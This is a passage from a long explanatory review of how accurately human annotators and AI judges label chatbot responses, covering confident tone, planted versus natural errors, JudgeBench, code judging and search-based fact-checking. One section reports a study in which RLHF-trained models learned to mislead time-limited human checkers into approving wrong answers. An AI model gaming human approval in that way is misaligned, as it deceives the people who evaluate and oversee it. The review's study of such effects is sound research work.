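| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
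| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers judged the assertive responses more accurate than the cautious ones, but the researchers judged them less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people trust a confident writer, so they look less hard for mistakes or dismiss the ones they suspect. They also suggest that the researchers found the cautious responses more accurate because these tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

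The crowdworkers missed most of the errors even in ordinary responses, which were written without any instruction about tone. If every error they reported was real, they found about a fifth of the errors in those responses, about a tenth in the assertive ones, and possibly more than half in the cautious ones.

It is less certain how much the true error rate rose with assertiveness. The researchers' percentages match 6 wrong responses out of 48 in the cautious group and 14 out of 57 in the assertive group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers could also see the tone of the responses they annotated and knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers could only have been right if errors were less than a third as common in assertive responses as in cautious ones, and the researchers' annotations show no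 sign of that.

These crowdworkers had advantages that many annotators lack. They were native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on earlier tasks, and the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But those instructions are weak evidence that anyone did check, because the workers had little time. They received 60 pence per pair, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two responses.

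As an attention check in an earlier part of the study, the researchers included some responses to a different prompt. Annotators rated these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked them as less factual, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have made the text look less true, much as a confident tone made it look more true.

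Even errors that people notice may have little effect on their overall judgment of a response. Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators mark errors and another score the same responses for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. Longer responses also scored higher, until they became repetitive. When annotators had to check for errors before giving a quality score, their scores reflected the errors more closely, so the design of the rating form can affect what the scores measure.

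Hosking and colleagues' study shows that a human label in favour of a confident response is weaker evidence than it appears. They tested no AI judge, so the study can't establish whether the AI or the human is right when they disagree. Training on such labels may also make a chatbot more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality, but the models differed in other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

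### A few wrong details in a factual response

The most direct comparison of people and an AI judge comes from a smaller experiment in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses, usually about five sentences long, to each of 100 prompts that call for a detailed factual answer. The researchers then changed one to three facts by hand in one response in each pair, such as a name, number or date, and tried to leave the style alone. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the response marked as worse gives the tower nine stories and mentions possible sabotage, while the other gives it eight.

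These pairs avoid the main difficulty with Wu and Aji's pairs. Both responses have the same writer and are similar in length and style, so an annotator or AI judge who prefers the one with the planted errors probably didn't notice them.

Three people labelled the whole set. When they picked a winner, they chose the response without planted errors 76.8% of the time, and they called 18% of pairs a tie. Findeis and colleagues describe them only as non-expert annotators and don't report whether they could use a search engine, which matters a great deal.

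GPT-4o's accuracy depended on how the researchers used it:

- With a simple prompt asking for the better text, it was right 63% of the time.
- With a longer prompt, which also told it to write its own answer for comparison, it was right 78% of the time.
- With a fact-checking system built around it, it was right 80% or 81% of the time, depending on the prompt it fell back on when the system saw nothing to check.

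The fact-checking system splits each response into individual claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for evidence. GPT-4o then chooses between the responses after seeing the results. Giving GPT-4o only a search tool did not help, and with the longer prompt it often failed to return a usable verdict.

The 76.8% slightly overstates the annotators' accuracy, because it leaves out the pairs on which they saw no difference. Across all their verdicts, they were right 63% of the time, wrong 19% and undecided 18%. If they had settled every tie by tossing a coin, they would have been right about 72% of the time. At that accuracy, and if GPT-4o and the annotators erred independently, GPT-4o would have been right in about 40% of their disagreements with the simple prompt, 58% with the longer one and 61% with the fact-checking system.

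The same model goes from losing most disputes to winning most of them when the prompt changes. This is the experiment's best-supported finding, because an improvement of 15 points is large even for a set of 100 pairs. The model's lead over the human annotators is less certain, because an accuracy of 80% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which almost reaches the annotators' 72%.

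The planted truth isn't perfect either. GPT-4o-mini may have made mistakes of its own in the response that was supposed to be better. Findeis and colleagues corrected those they noticed, but they claim only that the edited response is likely to be the less accurate one. An annotator or a judge who caught a natural error that the researchers had missed could have received a mark against them for it. (The study also covers math and code, where an answer key or tests can settle the matter.)

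### Reviewers with nearly an hour per item

Lack of time may explain the human errors so far. Reviewers had much more time in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study where the median review took about 50 minutes. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals.

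Two AI critics reviewed the same code: ChatGPT with a prompt, and CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs. Other contractors judged whether each review had caught the planted bug, without knowing who wrote it. Both critics caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs planted in the same way, but the prompted ChatGPT had no such training.

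The planting procedure, if anything, put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers asked contractors, as they inserted each bug, to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. It is therefore impressive that the AI critics still did better.

McAleese and colleagues attribute people's lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge (for example, of a particular Python library), and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs. Counting caught bugs favors longer reviews, because a reviewer who lists more suspected problems will catch more of the planted bugs. It also doesn't penalize reports of trivial or non-existent problems, and the AI critics made many more of these than people did. Such reports would matter when choosing between two programs, because a judge that invents a serious bug in the correct program may pick the wrong one, even if it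 is good at finding real bugs.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Developers care about the mistakes that chatbots actually make, which AI models seem to find harder to detect than planted ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could mark the incorrect words in long image captions. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding errors without flagging correct words. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot false citations, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the citations made by altering an entry and 66% of those a language model had made up.

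Neither task involves choosing between two chatbot responses, so the size of the gap may not carry over to that choice. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue more generally that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the test, including how the test's errors were produced. The ranking of models may change less than their scores. *DetailVerifyBench* found that performance on planted errors could still indicate which models do better on real ones.

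One likely reason for the gap is that a planted error is a small change to otherwise sound text, so it may clash with the sentences around it. A natural error often fits its surroundings because the model wrote the rest of the passage to go with it. Planted errors can also be implausible. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), people found only a little over half of the errors inserted by GPT-4 convincing and realistic.

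Another problem with Wu and Aji's design is that GPT-4 wrote the errors and then judged them. To plant an error on request, a model generally has to recognize that the claim is false. If it makes the same error by accident, it may well accept the claim as a judge too. The planted errors were thus largely ones GPT-4 could recognize, an advantage the crowdworkers didn't have. Claude-1 also outperformed the crowdworkers, even though it did not write the answers, which suggests that this advantage wasn't the whole explanation. However, two language models may have learned many of the same facts. Findeis and colleagues reduced the problem by planting the errors by hand.

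The gap between models and people may also be smaller for natural errors than for planted ones. McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare AI and human reviews on two sets of code. The contractors preferred the AI reviews more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted, and still preferred them, but only 63% of the time, when the bugs were ChatGPT's own. The comparison is imperfect because a human annotator had already caught the natural bugs, so that set left out the bugs people tend to miss.

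Researchers who avoid planting errors have to decide what counts as a natural one, and that can favour people too. For *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot responses, native speakers and two AI judges searched the same responses. An error found by a person was included if a second person agreed, while one found by a model was included only if two people agreed. This is a sensible way to keep out false alarms, particularly on questions of culture. But it would also have excluded any real error that a model noticed and people couldn't recognize, and those are the errors on which an AI judge might be right and human annotators wrong.

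## Math and code responses scored by answer keys and tests

When a math problem has a known answer or a programming problem comes with tests, researchers can establish which of two responses is correct, even if no annotator would have noticed the mistake. The mistakes are also natural, because a model makes them while trying to answer the question.

### From an exam question to a response pair

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, turned existing exams and contests into a test for AI judges. Their procedure has five steps:

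1. Take a difficult question that has an answer key or a set of program tests.
2. Have one strong model, GPT-4o, answer it several times.
3. Grade each response against the key.
4. Drop the question if the responses are all right or all wrong.
5. Otherwise, pair a right response with a wrong one. The right one is the known winner.

This produced 350 pairs, of which 154 come from college-level multiple-choice questions, 98 from reasoning puzzles, 56 from math problems and 42 from coding contests.

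Using one model for both responses keeps their style similar. If two models had written them, a judge could have chosen based on style or favored its own writing, and a weak model's mistakes might have been too easy to spot. Using one model also makes the pairs harder to judge, because a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will probably struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

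The drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a second set of 270 pairs and chose the correct response in only 44.8% of them, compared with 64.3% of the pairs GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o also did worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, but only by about three points.

Tan and colleagues hold that a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then have a style that people like. By this standard, if a user asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. If both responses try to answer, the correct one is better, however bad its explanation is.

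### JudgeBench scores in 2024 and 2026

Tan and colleagues showed each pair of responses to the judge in both orders. They counted the judge as right if it picked the correct response both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. They counted it as wrong if it picked a different response when the order changed.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran much newer models on the same 350 pairs. For their main scores, they presented each pair in one randomly chosen order and ran most of the reasoning models on a low-effort setting. The first four rows below come from Tan and colleagues and the rest from Li, Miao and colleagues.

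| Judge | Orders scored | Correct response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked only for its preference | Both | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to write its own answer first | Both | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Both | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | One | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One | 93.1% |

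Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. That comparison is right for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps its choice when the responses are swapped. A judge that guessed again after the swap would be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. GPT-4o was therefore probably doing more than guessing, but it still failed on about half of the pairs.

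Scoring a judge on only one order of the responses is more lenient than requiring it to be right in both, and the difference varies by judge. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0% in one order, but its verdict changed when the responses were swapped on 99 of the 350 pairs. If it did equally well in the reversed order, it was right in both orders on about 50% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra's verdict changed on 0.9% of pairs, so the stricter rule would lower its score by at most one percentage point. Strong models have improved at this task since 2024, and the earlier finding that they can barely do it no longer holds.

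Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning before the verdict. For example, o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort. Li and colleagues also tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict and its probability without writing anything. On pairs of programs where the bug is visible in the text, JEV was right every time and GPT-6 Astra was right 99.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the solution, JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%. A person who reads two solutions without working through them may face a similar limit, although neither study tested this.

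Judging also depends on being able to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves and found that each model's overall accuracy at solving them was close to its accuracy as a judge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. This fits Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong math answers when it had a solution to compare them with.

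The totals don't show how results differed between math and code. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the math pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the problems. On code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the correct program in only 64.3% of pairs. By 2026 this weakness in judging code had largely gone, at least on these problems. GPT-6 Astra chose the correct program in 41 of the 42 coding pairs.

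There are two reasons not to expect 93% accuracy on the pairs a developer would collect today. The JudgeBench questions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. More importantly, GPT-4o wrote all the responses, so GPT-6 Astra was judging the work of a much weaker model, while a developer training a current chatbot needs a judge for that chatbot's responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's poor results on pairs of its own responses suggest that judging a model as strong as the judge can be much harder.

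Li and colleagues' other tests only partly address this. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.7% on 170 of the pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, and 88.2% on 400 pairs from PPE, another test with known correct responses. In the Claude pairs, GPT-6 Astra still wasn't judging its own responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model.

### When AI judges prefer the wrong program

JudgeBench keeps style roughly constant, but a coding experiment by Findeis and colleagues shows what can happen when styles differ. They took 310 competition problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. Each pair contained the correct solution supplied with the problem and a GPT-4 program that failed the tests.

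Judges without tools, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. Even the detailed prompt that had worked best on factual errors, which has the judge write its own answer first, reached only 38%.

Random guessing alone can't explain these scores. A judge that guessed would score near 50%. With 310 pairs, chance could move that figure by about 6 points either way, but even the best of these judges scored 8 points below 50%. Something the judges liked must have been more common in the incorrect programs.

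The judge that scored 38% picked GPT-4's program in the other 62% of pairs. If it never recognized the correct program, 62% is the rate at which it favored GPT-4's. If it did recognize the correct program in 20 of every 100 pairs, it chose correctly in only 18 of the remaining 80, so it picked GPT-4's program in 78% of those. The more often it recognized the correct program, the stronger its bias must have been in the other pairs.

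Findeis and colleagues suggest self-enhancement bias, a model's tendency to prefer text like its own, as an explanation. This is plausible because the judges and the model that wrote the incorrect programs all came from OpenAI. But the experiment can't show whether the judges favor OpenAI's models in particular or the way language models in general write code. Using a judge from another company would help distinguish the two, as would testing pairs of programs both written by humans.

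Developers need to know whether a judge's errors come from ignorance or bias. Guesses add noise to the labels, and a reward model can average some of it out with more data. But if the judge is consistently biased, the reward model learns the bias, in this case a preference for programs that resemble GPT-4's even when they don't work. More labels from the same judge would only reinforce that preference, and a majority vote among judges with the same bias wouldn't remove it.

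### Letting the judge run the program

Running the code removed most of the problem. Findeis and colleagues built a system that sends each program to a code interpreter, where a model can write its own tests, run them over several steps and reach a conclusion. The judge sees the conclusions for both programs before it decides. Accuracy rose from 31% to 71% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 38% to 72% with the best general-purpose prompt.

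The weak model gained about as much as the strong one, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the test results. The system was still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. That is unsurprising if the judge writes its own tests, because a program can pass a few simple tests and fail on the unusual inputs that contest organizers include.

Findeis and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and a search tool without the surrounding procedure hardly changed its accuracy. The full system lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple programming exercises, where models in the GPT-4 class were already right more than 97% of the time unaided. The researchers suspect that the code interpreter added noise.

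The results on math were mixed. In one test, Findeis and colleagues took the 116 problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and paired each official solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. The system with tools chose the official solution only about 56% of the time, which is compatible with guessing for a sample of 116 pairs. The prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer did better without any tools.

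The choice of problems explains part of this. GPT-4o had already failed all of them, so a judge running on GPT-4o was likely to repeat its mistakes when checking the solutions. Running code helps with arithmetic, but it doesn't correct the error if the judge has misread a word problem and written code for the wrong calculation.

On 483 problems from RewardMATH, another collection of math problems with correct and incorrect solutions, the tools helped much more. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 92.8% with the simple prompt and from 87.9% to 92.6% with the detailed one. Nobody had filtered these problems to keep the ones GPT-4o gets wrong.

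### How well programmers do

Few studies score people and AI judges on the same pairs with a known correct response. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) does so with 660 pairs built from two collections of Python exercises. Each pair has a correct program written by a person and a language model's program that fails the tests.

Eighteen programmers took part, nearly all with more than two years' experience. Three labeled each pair, spending 6.8 minutes each on average, and their majority verdict was right on 84.9% of pairs.

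Liu and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more accurate than AI judges when the criterion is correctness. So in 2024, a panel of three programmers was probably the better source for disputed code labels of this kind. But a preference dataset often has just one annotator per pair. If the three programmers erred independently and each had to choose one of the two responses, the panel's majority accuracy of 84.9% implies that a single programmer was right about 76% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, a single programmer's accuracy was closer to 84.9%.

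In the same study, the programmers did worse at judging which of two programs was faster, measured by the number of processor instructions, and which was more secure, measured by an automatic analyzer. Across the three criteria, the majority failed to find the better program in 15.1% to 40.3% of pairs, and Liu and colleagues describe human labels as suboptimal for speed and security. The programmers never reported low confidence on any of the three criteria, so an annotator's confidence is a poor reason to side with the annotator in a dispute.

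It isn't clear that people would still be right more often than AI judges when they disagree about correctness. GPT-6 Astra was right on 99.3% of Li and colleagues' 297 pairs of simple programs with visible bugs, which also come from a set of Python exercises. If a current judge were right on 95% of Liu and colleagues' pairs and a single programmer on 76%, and their errors were independent, the judge would be right in about 86% of their disagreements.

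That calculation rests on an assumed score. It also calls for caution because in Liu and colleagues' pairs, as in the APPS experiment, a person wrote the correct program and a model wrote the incorrect one. A judge that prefers model-written code would lose points here too. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from the programs for this part of the test, since comments shouldn't affect whether code works, and they warn elsewhere that a model's comments can make faulty code "sound right". Removing the comments may have reduced the bias, but other features of style remain.

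### Bugs found and bugs invented

In the study by McAleese and colleagues, code reviewers had to describe each bug they reported, which shows whether they understood what was wrong. A verdict on which of two responses is better doesn't show this. The AI critics found more planted bugs than the human reviewers but also raised more false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran their trained critics on real ChatGPT training data that human annotators had rated "flawless", and the critics found hundreds of errors. Most of these tasks didn't involve code, although the critics had trained on code. Where they found errors, the AI was right to disagree with the human label. The count is weak evidence of how often this happens, though, because it doesn't show how many of the critics' complaints were mistaken.

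Some contractors started from an AI critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and invented fewer. The contractors thus helped mainly by rejecting false claims, which is easier than finding a subtle bug unaided. But an invented bug can also mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have been right.

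The contractors are a fair sample of the people whose labels are in question, but they aren't the best reviewers available. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely outperform the models of the time.

### Human accuracy after training on human approval

Human labels can also become more or less accurate as chatbots get better at winning approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with people who had limited time to decide whether a single response was correct. Ten computer science and electronics students with Python experience checked programs, and 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, checked answers to reading questions. They gave the probability that each response was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known answers.

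The participants judged responses from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. They approved more of the trained model's responses, although these were not correct more often. They also misjudged the trained model's responses more often and accepted a larger share of the wrong ones.

This makes it risky to treat an annotator's accuracy as fixed. Training that rewards human approval can favor mistakes that people overlook, so a programmer who is right on 76% of pairs from one model may do worse on pairs from the next. The experiment doesn't show that an AI judge would do better on the same responses, and training that rewards an AI judge's approval could also produce mistakes that the judge overlooks.

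### Errors in answer keys

Answer keys and tests are sometimes wrong. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that the automatic check rejected some correct responses because of small differences in format. In a pair with such a response, both responses could be correct, and a judge could pick the one marked correct just by noticing the other's odd format. The team also had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses and removed those on which it disagreed with the automatic check. They inspected the disagreements and confirmed that format was the cause.

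Answer keys can also be wrong. Findeis and colleagues compared their 116 hard GSM8K problems with published lists of errors, solved the remaining problems by hand, and found two wrong keys. On both problems, their system with tools consistently chose GPT-4o's correct solution and was marked wrong.

Two errors in 116 hardly affect a comparison between judges that are right 56% of the time. They matter more for judges with scores near the top, because even a perfect judge would score only about 98%. Choosing problems that a strong model fails also tends to include more problems with wrong answer keys, since the model's correct answers to those problems are marked wrong.

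GPT-6 Astra disagreed with JudgeBench's answer key on 24 of the 350 response pairs. One member of Li and colleagues' team reviewed these 24 without seeing the key or the judges' verdicts, and a second settled the doubtful ones. They confirmed the key on only 5 pairs, sided with GPT-6 Astra on 2, and named no winner on the other 17. The questions are hard, so the key may be correct on some of those 17 even though the reviewers couldn't confirm it. Still, a difference of two or three points (about ten pairs) between the leading judges on JudgeBench is weak evidence that one is better.

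### Right answers with bad reasoning

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. This is most likely with multiple-choice questions, which supply 44% of the JudgeBench pairs and have up to ten options each. A model that guesses at random among ten options has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). It will almost certainly be wrong at least once too, so the question usually stays in the test, even though the "correct" response is no better reasoned than the other.

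Real models rarely guess as blindly as in this example, and the share of such pairs in JudgeBench is unknown. But the example shows how a careful judge can disagree with the answer key without either making a simple mistake. Under the key, a response that reasons well but slips in the last line may lose to one that guessed the right letter. For a developer who wants a chatbot to explain math to students, the key may give the wrong label to train on.

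Tests can also miss errors, since a program that passes may still fail on inputs the tests don't include. Liu and colleagues used versions of their exercises with extensive tests, which can detect subtle bugs, so their labels are more reliable than labels based on a few sample inputs.

### Preferences between working programs

Programmers want more than correct code, and answer keys and tests can't show which of two working programs is better. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) estimated how much weight people and AI judges give to different qualities. In code completion, judges gave more weight than people did to whether the code worked and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In edits to existing code, judges again gave less weight to clarity. In chat, they gave more weight than people did to explanations and less to details specific to the field.

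An AI judge can pick the program that passes the tests more often than a programmer does and still be worse at predicting which program the programmer would use. The judge's emphasis on working code helps when one program crashes. But if both run correctly and the second is easier to read, the judge may call a tie or pick the first, and the tests won't show that the human label was better.

The human label may not be reliable in that situation either. In a separate part of their study, Liu and colleagues had one model write several solutions to each of 309 programming tasks and selected the two that differed most. Three programmers then chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if they saw no difference. Only 145 of the pairs received a preference that no programmer contradicted.

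## Factual claims checked against sources

Most factual prompts have no answer key. To find out whether a chatbot's biography of an actor is accurate, someone has to look up the claims, and an AI judge with a search engine can do the same.

### SAFE and the claim to beat people

An early comparison comes from a Google DeepMind team. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to check a long response. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe its steps:

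1. Split the response into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" needs the name of the film.
3. Drop statements that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. Write a Google query for each remaining statement and collect the results, five times by default.
5. Decide whether the results support the statement.

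Findeis and colleagues' fact-checking system for response pairs works in much the same way.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with human labels on 16,011 facts. The two agreed on 72% of them, according to The Decoder, and in a sample of 100 disputed facts SAFE was right on 76 and the annotators on 19. Presumably neither was right on the other five. By the accuracy-gap identity, SAFE was therefore about 16 percentage points more accurate than the annotators (0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19) ≈ 0.16). Sampling error alone could shift this estimate by about 4 points either way.

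The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the adjudicators settled the 100 disputes. Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports who they were, whether they knew which label came from SAFE, or what sources they could use.

Access to sources could matter a lot here. The human labels came from an earlier dataset, probably the one built from AI-written biographies in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), since the cost of $4 per response is the same and the number of facts is similar. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to decide whether English Wikipedia supported each fact, not whether the fact was true.

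Zhao and colleagues give an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Wikipedia's page about *The Devil's Advocate* supports the claim that Taylor Hackford directed the film, but its page about Flaherty does not. An annotator who reads only the actor's page will mark the claim as unsupported, and an adjudicator who searches the web will side with the AI. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts that their annotators had marked as unsupported, they found three annotation errors, typically of this kind.

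A separate test suggests how much the choice of source can affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies and used their majority vote as the standard. An automatic checker that used a single Wikipedia page matched this standard on 70% of facts, while SAFE matched it on 84%. Some of SAFE's lead over the original annotators may therefore have come from searching more widely rather than judging the evidence better.

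Wei and colleagues nevertheless described the performance of such systems as "superhuman". VentureBeat reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker. He was right that beating these annotators doesn't show that SAFE would beat professional fact-checkers. But preference datasets often rely on crowdworkers too, so the comparison is still relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust the labels in those datasets.

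SAFE is now mainly of historical interest. It ran on GPT-3.5, and most of its failures came from faulty reasoning, but a better model doesn't make its procedure suitable for difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE with GPT-4.1 on claims from long AI-written research reports, and SAFE was right on only 55.9% of them. It tended to reject claims when its search snippets didn't contain the evidence. Their own checker, which also looks for details in the full documents, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

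### An AI judge and 475 crowdworkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed comparison of crowdworkers with an AI judge that uses search. It took 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Human raters trained in fact-checking had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority of three such ratings as the correct verdict.

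The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and explained whether they supported each claim. It was supposed to label a sentence accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The human annotators were 475 crowdworkers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The annotators completed a short tutorial, had to pass a quiz, and could research the sentences online. On average, they rated about one sentence every 2.4 minutes.

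The judge matched the golden label on 87.7% of sentences and individual crowdworkers did so 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the roughly five crowdworker ratings per sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which would cut the judge's lead over the group from 7 points to 3.)

At these accuracies, as calculated earlier, the judge would be right in about 70% of its disagreements with a single crowdworker if their errors were independent. It would be right in 63% of its disagreements with the majority vote, or 56% using the appendix's figure. A developer with several human labels per item therefore has much less reason to overrule them than one with a single label.

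The scoring probably understates how well people can tell true sentences from false ones. Crowdworkers had the option to say that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence or that it didn't need assessment, and both answers counted as wrong. The judge always chose between accurate and inaccurate, so it could still guess correctly when it had little evidence.

### Using the judge's confidence to decide whom to trust

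An overall lead doesn't mean that the judge is the better source for every sentence. Jain and colleagues looked for the exceptions by measuring how consistently the judge reached its verdict:

1. Run the judge 50 times on the same sentence.
2. Discard the runs that fail an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average.
3. Take the majority verdict of the remaining runs.
4. Use the share of runs that gave this verdict as the judge's confidence. With two possible verdicts, it lies between 0.5 and 1.

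For example, if the judge rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. If it does so in all 33, the confidence is 1. The judge was right more often when its confidence was higher.

The team then set a threshold of 0.62 and used the crowdworkers' majority vote for any sentence at or below it. This applied to 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The accuracies given below for the other 1,638 sentences were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

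| Judge's confidence | Sentences | Judge | Crowdworkers' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The crowdworkers' accuracy also fell on the low-confidence sentences, but by 11 points, compared with 32 for the judge. Using the crowdworkers' labels for these sentences and the judge's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and produced about 30 more correct labels than the judge alone.

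A developer can therefore settle disputes by keeping the judge's label when the judge's confidence is high and using the human majority's label when it is low. The gain in accuracy may be somewhat smaller on new data because, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. A range of other thresholds also improved accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

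The rule can't catch mistakes that the judge makes consistently. The judge was wrong on about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the threshold on roughly 125 of them. If a judge relies on the same unreliable website in every run, its confidence will be high and nobody will review its mistake.

### Showing people the judge's work

People might do even better on the difficult sentences if they could see what the judge had found. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of crowdworkers each a different form of help and compared them with a group that worked unaided. Some groups saw only search results, with or without selected quotes. Others also saw the judge's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

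These are the average accuracies of individual crowdworkers on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the judge's accuracy.

| Help shown | Judge's verdict right | Judge's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

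Showing people the judge's full output made them much more accurate when the judge was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The drop is due to over-reliance, which means following advice that makes people do worse than they would have done alone. Over-reliance did more harm here because the judge was wrong on almost 40% of these sentences. Averaged over the 280 sentences, following good advice raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by about 9 points and following bad advice lowered it by about 6.5.

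Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people can over-rely on AI to save effort. A crowdworker shown a finished argument can accept it or repeat the search, and accepting it is quicker. With only quotes and search results, the crowdworker still has to decide whether they support the sentence. The quotes may be useful even when the judge's verdict is wrong, because the judge can find the right page and then misread it.

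People still over-relied on the AI despite several warnings in the interface that its information could be misleading and instructions in the tutorial to be critical. Offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the full output.

The team also tried showing two arguments from the judge, one for each verdict. This prevented over-reliance but gave no benefit, and accuracy was 64.9%. People may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest form of help.

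The team tested nine forms of help, and only search results with quotes gave a statistically significant improvement over working unaided (p = 0.023). With nine tests, at least one result this strong could occur by chance almost one time in five even if none of the forms worked. The finding is plausible but needed another test.

The team then collected enough ratings from crowdworkers who had search results and quotes to take a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combined with the judge's labels for the other sentences, it gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the crowdworkers had no help.

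The evidence may not account for the whole two-point gain. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in this one, and the team ran no unaided group alongside it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high score.

### Why help stopped helping

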